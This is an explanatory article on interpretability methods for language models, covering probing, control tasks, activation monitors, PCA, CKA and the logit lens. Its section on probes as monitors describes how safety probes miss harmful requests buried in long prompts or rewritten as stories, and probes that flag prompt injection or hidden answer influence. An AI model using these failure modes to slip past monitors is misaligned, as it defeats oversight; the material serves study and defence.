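# Interpretability methods for language model internals: representation analysis, salience maps, causal mediation and circuit analysis

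## The parts of a language model that the methods examine

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training then sets its millions or billions of numerical parameters. Interpretability research studies what such a network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Testing the outputs alone is not enough to determine this. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them very differently, one of them using a shortcut that fails on new inputs.

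Researchers look inside language models in four main ways. They study what information the model's internal vectors contain (representation analysis), score input words by their influence on an output (salience maps), swap internal values between two runs of the model (causal mediation analysis), and map the parts that together produce a behaviour (circuit analysis). Nearly all the models they study are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017.

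### One prompt through a transformer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". A model that has learned where the Colosseum is should continue with "Rome".

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An uncommon word such as "Colosseum" may be split into several tokens. An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many of these experiments, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each row has 768 numbers. GPT-2 then adds to each token's row a vector that encodes the token's position in the prompt.

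At this stage, the vector at "of" depends only on the word "of" and its position in the sentence. But the model predicts the next word from that last position, so information about the Colosseum has to get there.

Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds to it twice, once from a block of attention heads and once from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most later work has adopted it. An activation is any vector that the model computes at one layer and position, including the output of a single head or MLP layer. The model's components are its heads, MLP layers and neurons.

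An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$ it computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. To get the weights, it multiplies the stream at $i$ by one learned matrix (the result is the "query") and the stream at each $j$ by another (the "key"), takes the dot product of query and key, and scales it. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head's output at position $i$ is

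$$\text{head}(i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from that vector and in what form it adds it at $i$. A head at "of" with a large weight on "Colosseum" could bring over the landmark's location.

An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers after the nonlinear function are the neuron activations. If $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ and $w_u$ is the row of the second matrix that belongs to it, then

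$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_u n_u w_u .$$

Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its own fixed vector $w_u$, scaled by how active the neuron is. Ferrando and colleagues, following earlier work, interpret the layer as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns and each match retrieves the corresponding stored vector. Roughly, attention heads route information between positions, and MLP layers transform it and often supply facts.

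After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "of" by an unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Rome" has the highest probability if the model predicts correctly.

Current models differ in the details. In Llama 3, groups of heads share keys and values, and a neuron's activation is the product of two terms. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. Both keep the additive residual stream.

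### The output as a sum of parts

Since heads and MLP layers only ever add to the stream, the last vector at the final position is the embedding plus everything that the components have added. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ then gives

$$\text{logits}=\Big(x+\sum_{l,h}\text{head}_{l,h}+\sum_{l}\text{MLP}_l\Big)W_U ,$$

with $l$ running over layers and $h$ over the heads in a layer. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so each term in the brackets makes its own separate contribution to the logits. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Leaving aside some constants, its output is therefore a sum of 157 terms: one for the embedding, 144 for the heads and 12 for the MLP layers. A researcher can take any one of them and compute how far that component by itself pushed "Rome" up or down.

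The model normalises the vector before each block and before the unembedding, which involves dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. That divisor depends on all the terms that add up to the vector, so the normalised vector is not a strictly linear function of those terms. Researchers usually take the divisor from the actual run and hold it fixed, so that it rescales every term by the same factor.

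The more serious catch is that each term records only a component's direct contribution. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a stripped-down model of two layers, each with a single head that does nothing but multiply by a matrix, $W_1$ or $W_2$. Its output is

$$f(x)=xW_U+xW_1W_U+xW_2W_U+xW_1W_2W_U .$$

The last term comes from the second head processing what the first head added. In the sum over components, this term is counted as part of the second head's contribution, even though it would be zero without the first head. An early component in a large model can therefore be very important even if it has almost no direct effect on the logits.

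Researchers often measure an effect on the output with the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Rome" minus "Paris". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Apart from the normalisation, it is also the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector, the "Rome" column of $W_U$ minus the "Paris" column, so it splits into contributions from components just as the logits do. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that favours city names in general, cancels out.

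Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because the stream is a sum. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but the resulting change in probability depends on everything else in the stream. In their example, adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer merely gets less likely. If a model starts out confident of "Paris", almost any damage that flattens its predictions will look like progress towards "Rome", so it helps to check the two logits separately.

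### Concepts as directions

An activation is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Much of the field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If "located in Italy" has a direction, then the dot product of an activation with it measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of it to the activation should push the model's output towards Italian places. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in some such way. In the strong form of the hypothesis, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. The weak form, that some concepts correspond to directions, has much better support, since Barez and colleagues list several representations that do not fit a single direction.

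Single neurons are a natural place to start when choosing which directions to examine in an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices on either side to match, and the model would compute essentially the same outputs.

Single neurons are also hard to interpret, because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that models represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. According to the hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular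 directions for features, so the features interfere somewhat and each neuron helps represent many of them.

Researchers now dispute this. Neurons with several meanings are weak evidence for superposition, since they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give every feature its own. Cammarata, one of the two researchers who found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the pair had misread the circuit and that most neurons in current language models have one main job. Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

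### Three questions, and two kinds of evidence

Suppose a researcher records the residual stream at "Colosseum" halfway through the model. This vector probably contains a lot of information, including that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. A probe, a small classifier trained on such vectors, might well recover "Italy" from it.

A probe could find "Italy" in the vector even if the model takes its answer from somewhere else. To test whether the output depends on the vector, the researcher can replace it with its counterpart from "The Louvre is in the city of" and check whether the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, the vector carries information that the answer depends on. The test does not show how the parts compute the answer, including which heads carry the landmark's location to the last position, which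 MLP layers supply the fact, and what information each of them takes from the others.

Using the probe is a form of observation, because the researcher runs the model unchanged and reads its activations. Replacing the vector is an intervention, because the researcher changes the model's internal state during the run and compares the outputs. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting such techniques for non-experts, makes the same distinction between the logit lens, which translates an activation into the words most strongly associated with it, and activation patching, which is the replacement described above.

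| Method | Main question | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Representation analysis | What information does an activation contain? | Observation |
| Salience maps | Which input tokens does the output depend on? | Observation (gradients) or intervention on the input (deleting tokens) |
| Causal mediation analysis | Which activations does the output depend on? | Intervention |
| Circuit analysis | How do the parts compute the output? | Mostly intervention |

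The rows of the table overlap in practice. A researcher who finds a direction with a probe, then removes it from the activations and watches how the output changes, has moved from observing to intervening. Salience maps also fall between observing and intervening. A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change under a tiny change to the input, but the researcher doesn't actually make that change. Using the gradient to estimate the effect of a large change can give a result that is far off.

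Interventions give stronger evidence, but they can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Similarly, salience methods, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses. As a simpler first check, I would run the method on an untrained network. If it explains that network as well as a trained one, it has not found anything that the model learned.

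### Where the methods came from

Researchers have inspected the internals of multi-layer networks for about as long as they have trained them. In their 1986 account of backpropagation, Rumelhart and colleagues examined the weights and activations of their small networks to see what rules the networks had learned. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call this arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. Through the 1990s, others extracted rules and decision trees from trained networks, until the networks grew too large for the results to be readable.

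Two lines of work then developed largely apart. In computer vision, where neural networks became popular after 2012, the dominant method was the salience map, which used gradients to highlight the pixels that influenced a classification. Computational linguists sometimes used salience maps, but from about 2016 they were more interested in what information a language network's internal vectors contained, such as parts of speech or sentence structure. They studied this by training probes and by examining attention maps and single neurons. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for interpretability. Critics soon objected that probes showed only correlations. By then, some researchers had begun to manipulate activations directly, and in 2020 Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to the neurons and attention heads of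 language models.

The circuits programme began with research on vision models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for working out, from a network's weights, the algorithms that its neurons implement. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), he chose the name to distinguish this work from salience maps, which researchers increasingly distrusted. In 2021 Olah and others, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models and compared their task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

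This direction was new in vision research, but others had been pursuing much the same aims in language research for years. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums that computational linguists did not read. When the two groups did meet, the linguists complained that the newcomers were reinventing their methods without giving them credit.

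Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion over the word "mechanistic" to this history. They find four meanings in use: work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, any work that looks at a network's internals, work by the community that grew up around the circuits programme, and all interpretability research. The resulting classifications can be odd. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper Nanda credited with the technique. Mechanistic researchers are also using gradient-based salience again, though the term was meant to exclude it.

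Definitions still differ. Barez and colleagues require a study to examine the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them, so a probe alone does not qualify. Some researchers require a complete causal pathway from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work, including the discovery of induction heads. These attention heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B". The account of them explains how they find what followed the earlier "A", but not how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

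## How probes test what can be read from an activation

Researchers train a probe on the activations of an already trained language model, which stays unchanged. If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain information about the property in a form that this kind of classifier can extract.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where GPT-2 small represents the country that a landmark is in. The researcher writes many sentences about landmarks, labels each with its country, runs the frozen model on all of them, and stores the residual stream at the landmark's last token after each of the 12 layers. For every layer, the researcher then trains a separate classifier on the stored activations and their labels. A linear probe computes

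$$p(\text{country}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $W$ has one row per country and $b$ has one number per country. Each row of $W$ is a direction in activation space, and its dot product with $h$, plus the matching entry of $b$, is the score for that country. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label.

The test sentences should contain different landmarks from the training sentences. Otherwise the probe can succeed by memorising the label for each landmark, such as the Colosseum. Testing on a different kind of text, such as questions instead of statements, also helps show whether the probe depends on the wording of the training sentences.

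An accuracy of 88% means little without a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) lists the usual ones: always guessing the most common label, probing simpler vectors such as word embeddings, and probing the same network with random weights. The random network can be hard to beat, since even random layers pass on a good deal of information about the words.

The main alternative to a linear probe is an MLP probe, which puts one or more layers of neurons in between:

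$$p(\text{label}\mid h)=\text{softmax}(W_2\,g(W_1h)),$$

where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. A linear probe can only add up evidence. If a label applies when exactly one of two features is present, a linear probe can't get it right in all cases, but an MLP probe can. The MLP's flexibility is also its weakness, because the more a probe can work out for itself, the less its success reveals about the model.

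### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech. They used about 40,000 sentences in which each word had one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

A control task assigns a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it is tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only predict them correctly by identifying the word from the activation and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

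| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP score almost the same on the real tags. But the MLP also reproduces 92.8% of the meaningless tags, so it can identify almost every word and look up its tag. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a lookup table would do well on the real tags too. The MLP's 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo computes parts of speech from context. The linear probe is much worse at memorising, so it more likely relies on something that the activations of words with the same part of speech have in common. But selectivity only indicates whether a probe could have memorised the real tags, and the MLP may not have done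 so.

Shrinking the MLP to 10 hidden neurons barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. It was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not make the MLP more selective.

Choosing a probe is harder when the property is more complex. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. An MLP reached 92.3% accuracy on this task and 93.0% on the matching control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, had a selectivity of 6.6 but an accuracy of only 89.0%. Some of the MLP's 3.3-point advantage in accuracy may come from real information about sentence structure that ELMo stores in a nonlinear form.

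The control task only rules out that the probe memorised words, so a selective probe can still pick up something else that correlates with the label. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

Control accuracy also depends on the activations, not only on the probe. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe predicts the random tags with about 71% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 65% from its second layer and 76% from an untrained network. The difference must come from how easily the word can be identified from each set of activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same problem. Its probe, a trained prompt, reached 74% on random tags and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

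Random tags for each word don't work as a control when the property belongs to a whole sentence, so researchers have to design a control for whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the activations and their labels. The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 50 probes in the main analysis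 beat this control, on average by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Sometimes a control gives a clear result. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probes small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On the odd-or-even task, its probes reach at least 99.97% accuracy with the real labels, but stay within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline when the labels are shuffled between sequences.

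### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard it is to extract the labels from the activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when $p$ is 0.99. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes about 5.5 bits.

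Bob doesn't have the trained probe, however, so Alice has to pay for that as well. In the online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price. Both of them train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to send the next portion more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the amount each time. The total is

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}),$$

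where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $x$ and $y$ are the activations and labels, $S$ is the number of portions, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If the activations have a clear structure with respect to the labels, the probe finds it from a few examples and the code is short. If the probe has to memorise, it needs most of the data first, and the code is long.

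Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits, and training removes neurons that don't improve the probe's predictions enough to justify the bits they add. The two versions gave similar results.

They tested both methods on Hewitt and Liang's data. On ELMo's bottom layer, which has no information about context, a large MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the random tags never had a shorter code. On ELMo's next layer, the variational probe kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

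Code length and selectivity can rank layers differently. Selectivity is higher on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but the code for the real tags is shorter on the first (96 kilobits against 115). I think this is because a layer that makes words easy to identify gets lower selectivity but not a longer code. Code length also depends on the choice of probe, as Belinkov notes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy for a range of probe complexities, since researchers can easily game accuracy or complexity alone.

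### Can an activation contain more than the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to find out how much information an activation $R$ contains about a label $T$, they argue, the natural measure is the mutual information

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),$$

the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. A probe's cross-entropy can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty $H(T\mid R)$, apart from sampling error. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and an activation that encodes it.

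But the same reasoning undermines probing altogether. A model computes its activations from the sentence $S$ alone, and processing can't add information, so $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$. Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does, and a perfect probe would measure a property of English rather than of the model.

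This conclusion is correct but depends on a notion of information that ignores the cost of extracting it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, and is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader is able to use:

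$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can reach, without $X$ in the first term and with it in the second. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, it is what a linear probe estimates. Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. The word "Colosseum" already determines the country, but a linear classifier can't get "Italy" from an arbitrary token number. If it can do so from an activation in layer 6, also for landmarks it has never seen, then the model has done some work.

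Pimentel and colleagues concede that ease of extraction may be what researchers really care about, and mention Xu and colleagues' work as a possible attempt to define it. Pimentel and colleagues' own experiment shows why it matters, by comparing BERT, a 2018 transformer, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no higher than for fastText, even with the best of 50 deep probes, because real probes have limited training data.

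A probing result always depends on the type of probe researchers choose. For transformers, there is a good case for a linear probe. An attention head takes information from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, so a linear probe roughly shows what information a head could extract. An MLP layer could extract more.

### Information the model does not need

A model may not use some information even if a later layer could easily use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models for which a property was useless. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and another set on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets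 for tense, using training and test data that shared no verbs.

For one of the recurrent networks, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it had been useful, compared with 50% for guessing. Results for subject and object number were similar. Much of the information came from the models' initial pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still almost the same for both kinds of training.

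They also built an artificial task in which the model had to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers kept less of this irrelevant information.

These were recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, not transformers. The argument also applies to large language models, probably more strongly, because they have much more room for information that a particular answer doesn't need. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to intervene, for example by erasing the probe's direction from the activations.

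### Probes as monitors

When a probe is used only for detection, it matters less whether the model uses the information. For example, AI companies want to know when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but that is expensive. A probe adds almost no cost, because it reads activations the model already computes.

Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their main difficulty was that probes failed when the data changed. They started with a linear probe that averages its score over all $n$ tokens of the prompt:

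$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j .$$

After training on short prompts, the probe missed 13.7% of attacks in new short prompts and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long ones, such as a harmful request next to several code repositories. Averaging the scores across all tokens explains most of this increase. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +5, the request alone averages +5. Adding 900,000 harmless tokens that score −1 each lowers the average to about −1.

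Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain a few tokens that score high by accident. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The team chose a design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though it was trained without any long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked but took 22 times the resources.

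The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted as a classifier. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the two. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. The combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

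Some probes still work when the data changes. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect signs that an AI agent has encountered a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the agent retrieves. Probes trained on English transferred well to Chinese and vice versa. Without retraining, the probes also kept an AUROC of at least 0.95 against attacks designed to evade them. Larger training sets helped the probes generalise.

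A common hope is that monitors can catch things that don't show in the text, such as a model's reasons for an answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested how much of a monitor's success depends on information missing from the text. Their monitors, small LoRA adapters rather than linear probes, had to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user. Some monitors received activations from the run in which the model gave its answer. Others received only activations from a later run, in which the same model processed a paraphrase of the conversation or the same text in a different format.

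For Qwen3-14B, the monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the reformatted text and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across all models and tasks, the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. This advantage was consistent, and often larger for cases in which paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. Still, a monitor can mostly do this job without any trace of the computation that produced the answer, so a high score alone is poor evidence that it has detected something hidden.

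### Tracing what a probe responds to

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study what produces a probe's score inside the model. They replace each MLP layer with an approximation made of many features, few of which are active at a time, and trace how much each feature in the earlier layers contributes to the score $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $x$ is the activation. For comparison, they trace the model's next-token prediction in the same way.

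In Gemma-2-2B, a probe for toxic language had an average score of 103 at layer 22. Removing the features found only in the probe's trace lowered the average to 41 and never changed the predicted token. Removing the features found only in the predicted token's trace changed the token every time and left the average at 102. The paper concludes that the model represents a concept and produces its output through separate mechanisms.

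The results only partly support this. Removing the many features that appear in both traces lowered the toxicity score slightly more (by 66 points, against 61) and changed the token in 38% of cases. For a probe that separates true from false statements, the shared features mattered about three times as much as the probe-specific ones. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to that probe barely changed its score.

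The individual features show what the probes respond to. Much of the toxicity score comes from two features in the first layer that respond to insults and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment is about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect that the text is a review. A probe for multi-step reasoning depends partly on a feature for phrases like "formal or casual", which are typical of the comparison questions in its training data. One of the main features for truthfulness responds to place names, and many of the false statements in that dataset put a city in the wrong country. These probes could easily fail on toxic text without slurs, or on false statements that aren't about geography.

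## Reading activations as directions, words and learned features

A trained probe tests only for properties that a researcher has labeled. Other tools need fewer labels or none. They search for structure in a large set of activations, translate single activations into words, or break them into parts.

### Principal components and class means

Suppose a researcher has stored the residual stream at the last token of several thousand sentences. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes these $n$ activations and finds the direction along which they are most spread out:

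$$u_1=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u^\top(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is their average. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. Plotting each activation by its position along these two directions gives a flat picture of a space with thousands of dimensions. Since PCA uses no labels, any clusters in the picture come from the activations themselves. But the largest spread may come from sentence length or topic, and a concept that matters for the output may cause hardly any.

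The difference of class means needs labels but no training. The researcher averages the activations of the examples that have the property, does the same for those that lack it, and subtracts:

$$\theta=\mu_+-\mu_- .$$

The dot product $\theta^\top h$ then scores a new activation.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used both tools to look for a direction that separates true from false statements. They used templates, such as "The city of [name] is in [country]", to write short statements that locate cities, compare two numbers or translate Spanish words, and added negated versions of some. They ran these through three sizes of Llama 2 and recorded the residual stream at the end of each statement. True and false statements formed separate clusters in plots of the first two principal components, partly because statements from one template differ in few ways other than their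 truth.

The clusters could also reflect how probable the text is, since true sentences are often more probable. The negated statements help to rule this out, because a sentence like "Paris is not in France" is false but contains a familiar pairing. Marks and Tegmark also collected ordinary text with likely and unlikely endings, and directions that separated these did not reliably separate true from false. Directions from number comparisons did transfer to Spanish translations. In the smaller models, the directions for plain and negated statements lined up less well, so an apparent truth direction in a small model may reflect something simpler, such as how closely a city and a country are associated.

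The difference of means transferred to new kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression did, and adding it to activations changed the model's true-or-false judgements more. Geometry gives a reason to expect this. Suppose truth has direction $t$, and an unrelated property varies along a direction $v$ that is not at right angles to $t$. If the property is equally common among true and false statements, it cancels out in the subtraction and leaves $t$. Logistic regression instead tilts its direction away from $v$ to reduce the noise, which makes it a better classifier but a worse estimate of $t$. The difference of means fails to isolate $t$ when another property differs on average between true and false statements. If the true statements are longer, for example, it includes a direction for length.

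### Comparing two sets of activations

To compare two layers, two models, or one model with and without an instruction, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both sets of activations have to come from the same tokens. With one token per row in the matrices $X$ and $Y$, and the average subtracted from each column, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

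where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. One can get the same number by tabulating the dot products between all pairs of tokens, once for each set, and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is therefore high when tokens that are similar in one set are also similar in the other. The two sets can even have different numbers of dimensions.

A score of 1 means that the sets match after a rotation and a uniform rescaling, but the activations may still differ, and later layers may use them differently. A score just below 1 can also hide differences that matter. Usama and Chang (2026) inadvertently show this in *The System Prompt Illusion*. They compared 17 models with and without system prompts, the instructions that developers place before a conversation, and counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models,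 prompts that assign a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed about 50% of layers. Safety instructions changed 7%, only slightly more than near-empty prompts (5%). Yet linear probes could identify the kind of prompt at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions but do not deeply act on them.

Their own mathematics undercuts this conclusion. They prove that if $Y=X+E$ for a small change $E$, then to leading order

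$$1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\le\frac{2\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F}.$$

If most of the spread in $X$ lies along one direction, a change a tenth as large as that spread lowers CKA by at most about 0.02, so the layer counts as unchanged. Such a change could easily determine whether the model refuses a request, given earlier evidence that a single direction controls refusal.

Usama and Chang also swapped activations to test whether the changed layers matter. In 16 of the 17 models, undoing the prompt's effect at the five most changed layers altered the output more than undoing it at the five least changed. But the swaps at the most changed layers also altered the activations more, so one would expect a larger effect anyway.

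### Translating an activation into vocabulary words

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to a vector from a middle layer. It and its successors fit one formula:

$$p_\ell=\text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(h_\ell M_\ell+b_\ell)\,W_U\big),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. For the logit lens, $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix and $b_\ell$ is zero, so the activation goes in as it is. The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. On the Colosseum prompt, a researcher could watch at which layer "Rome" rises to the top.

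Skipping the remaining layers assumes that they add nothing, which is roughly true near the end of the model but not early on. The later layers add a vector whose average isn't zero, and earlier layers may store information along directions that $W_U$ does not pick up. An early activation also mostly encodes the current token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found that in some small models the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. A nonsensical ranking at an early layer is therefore no evidence that the model has not yet computed anything useful.

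Their tuned lens learns $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer while the model stays frozen. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final ones. The vector $b_\ell$ can add the later layers' average contribution, and $M_\ell$ can convert between the two layers' coordinates. This makes the early layers' rankings far more sensible.

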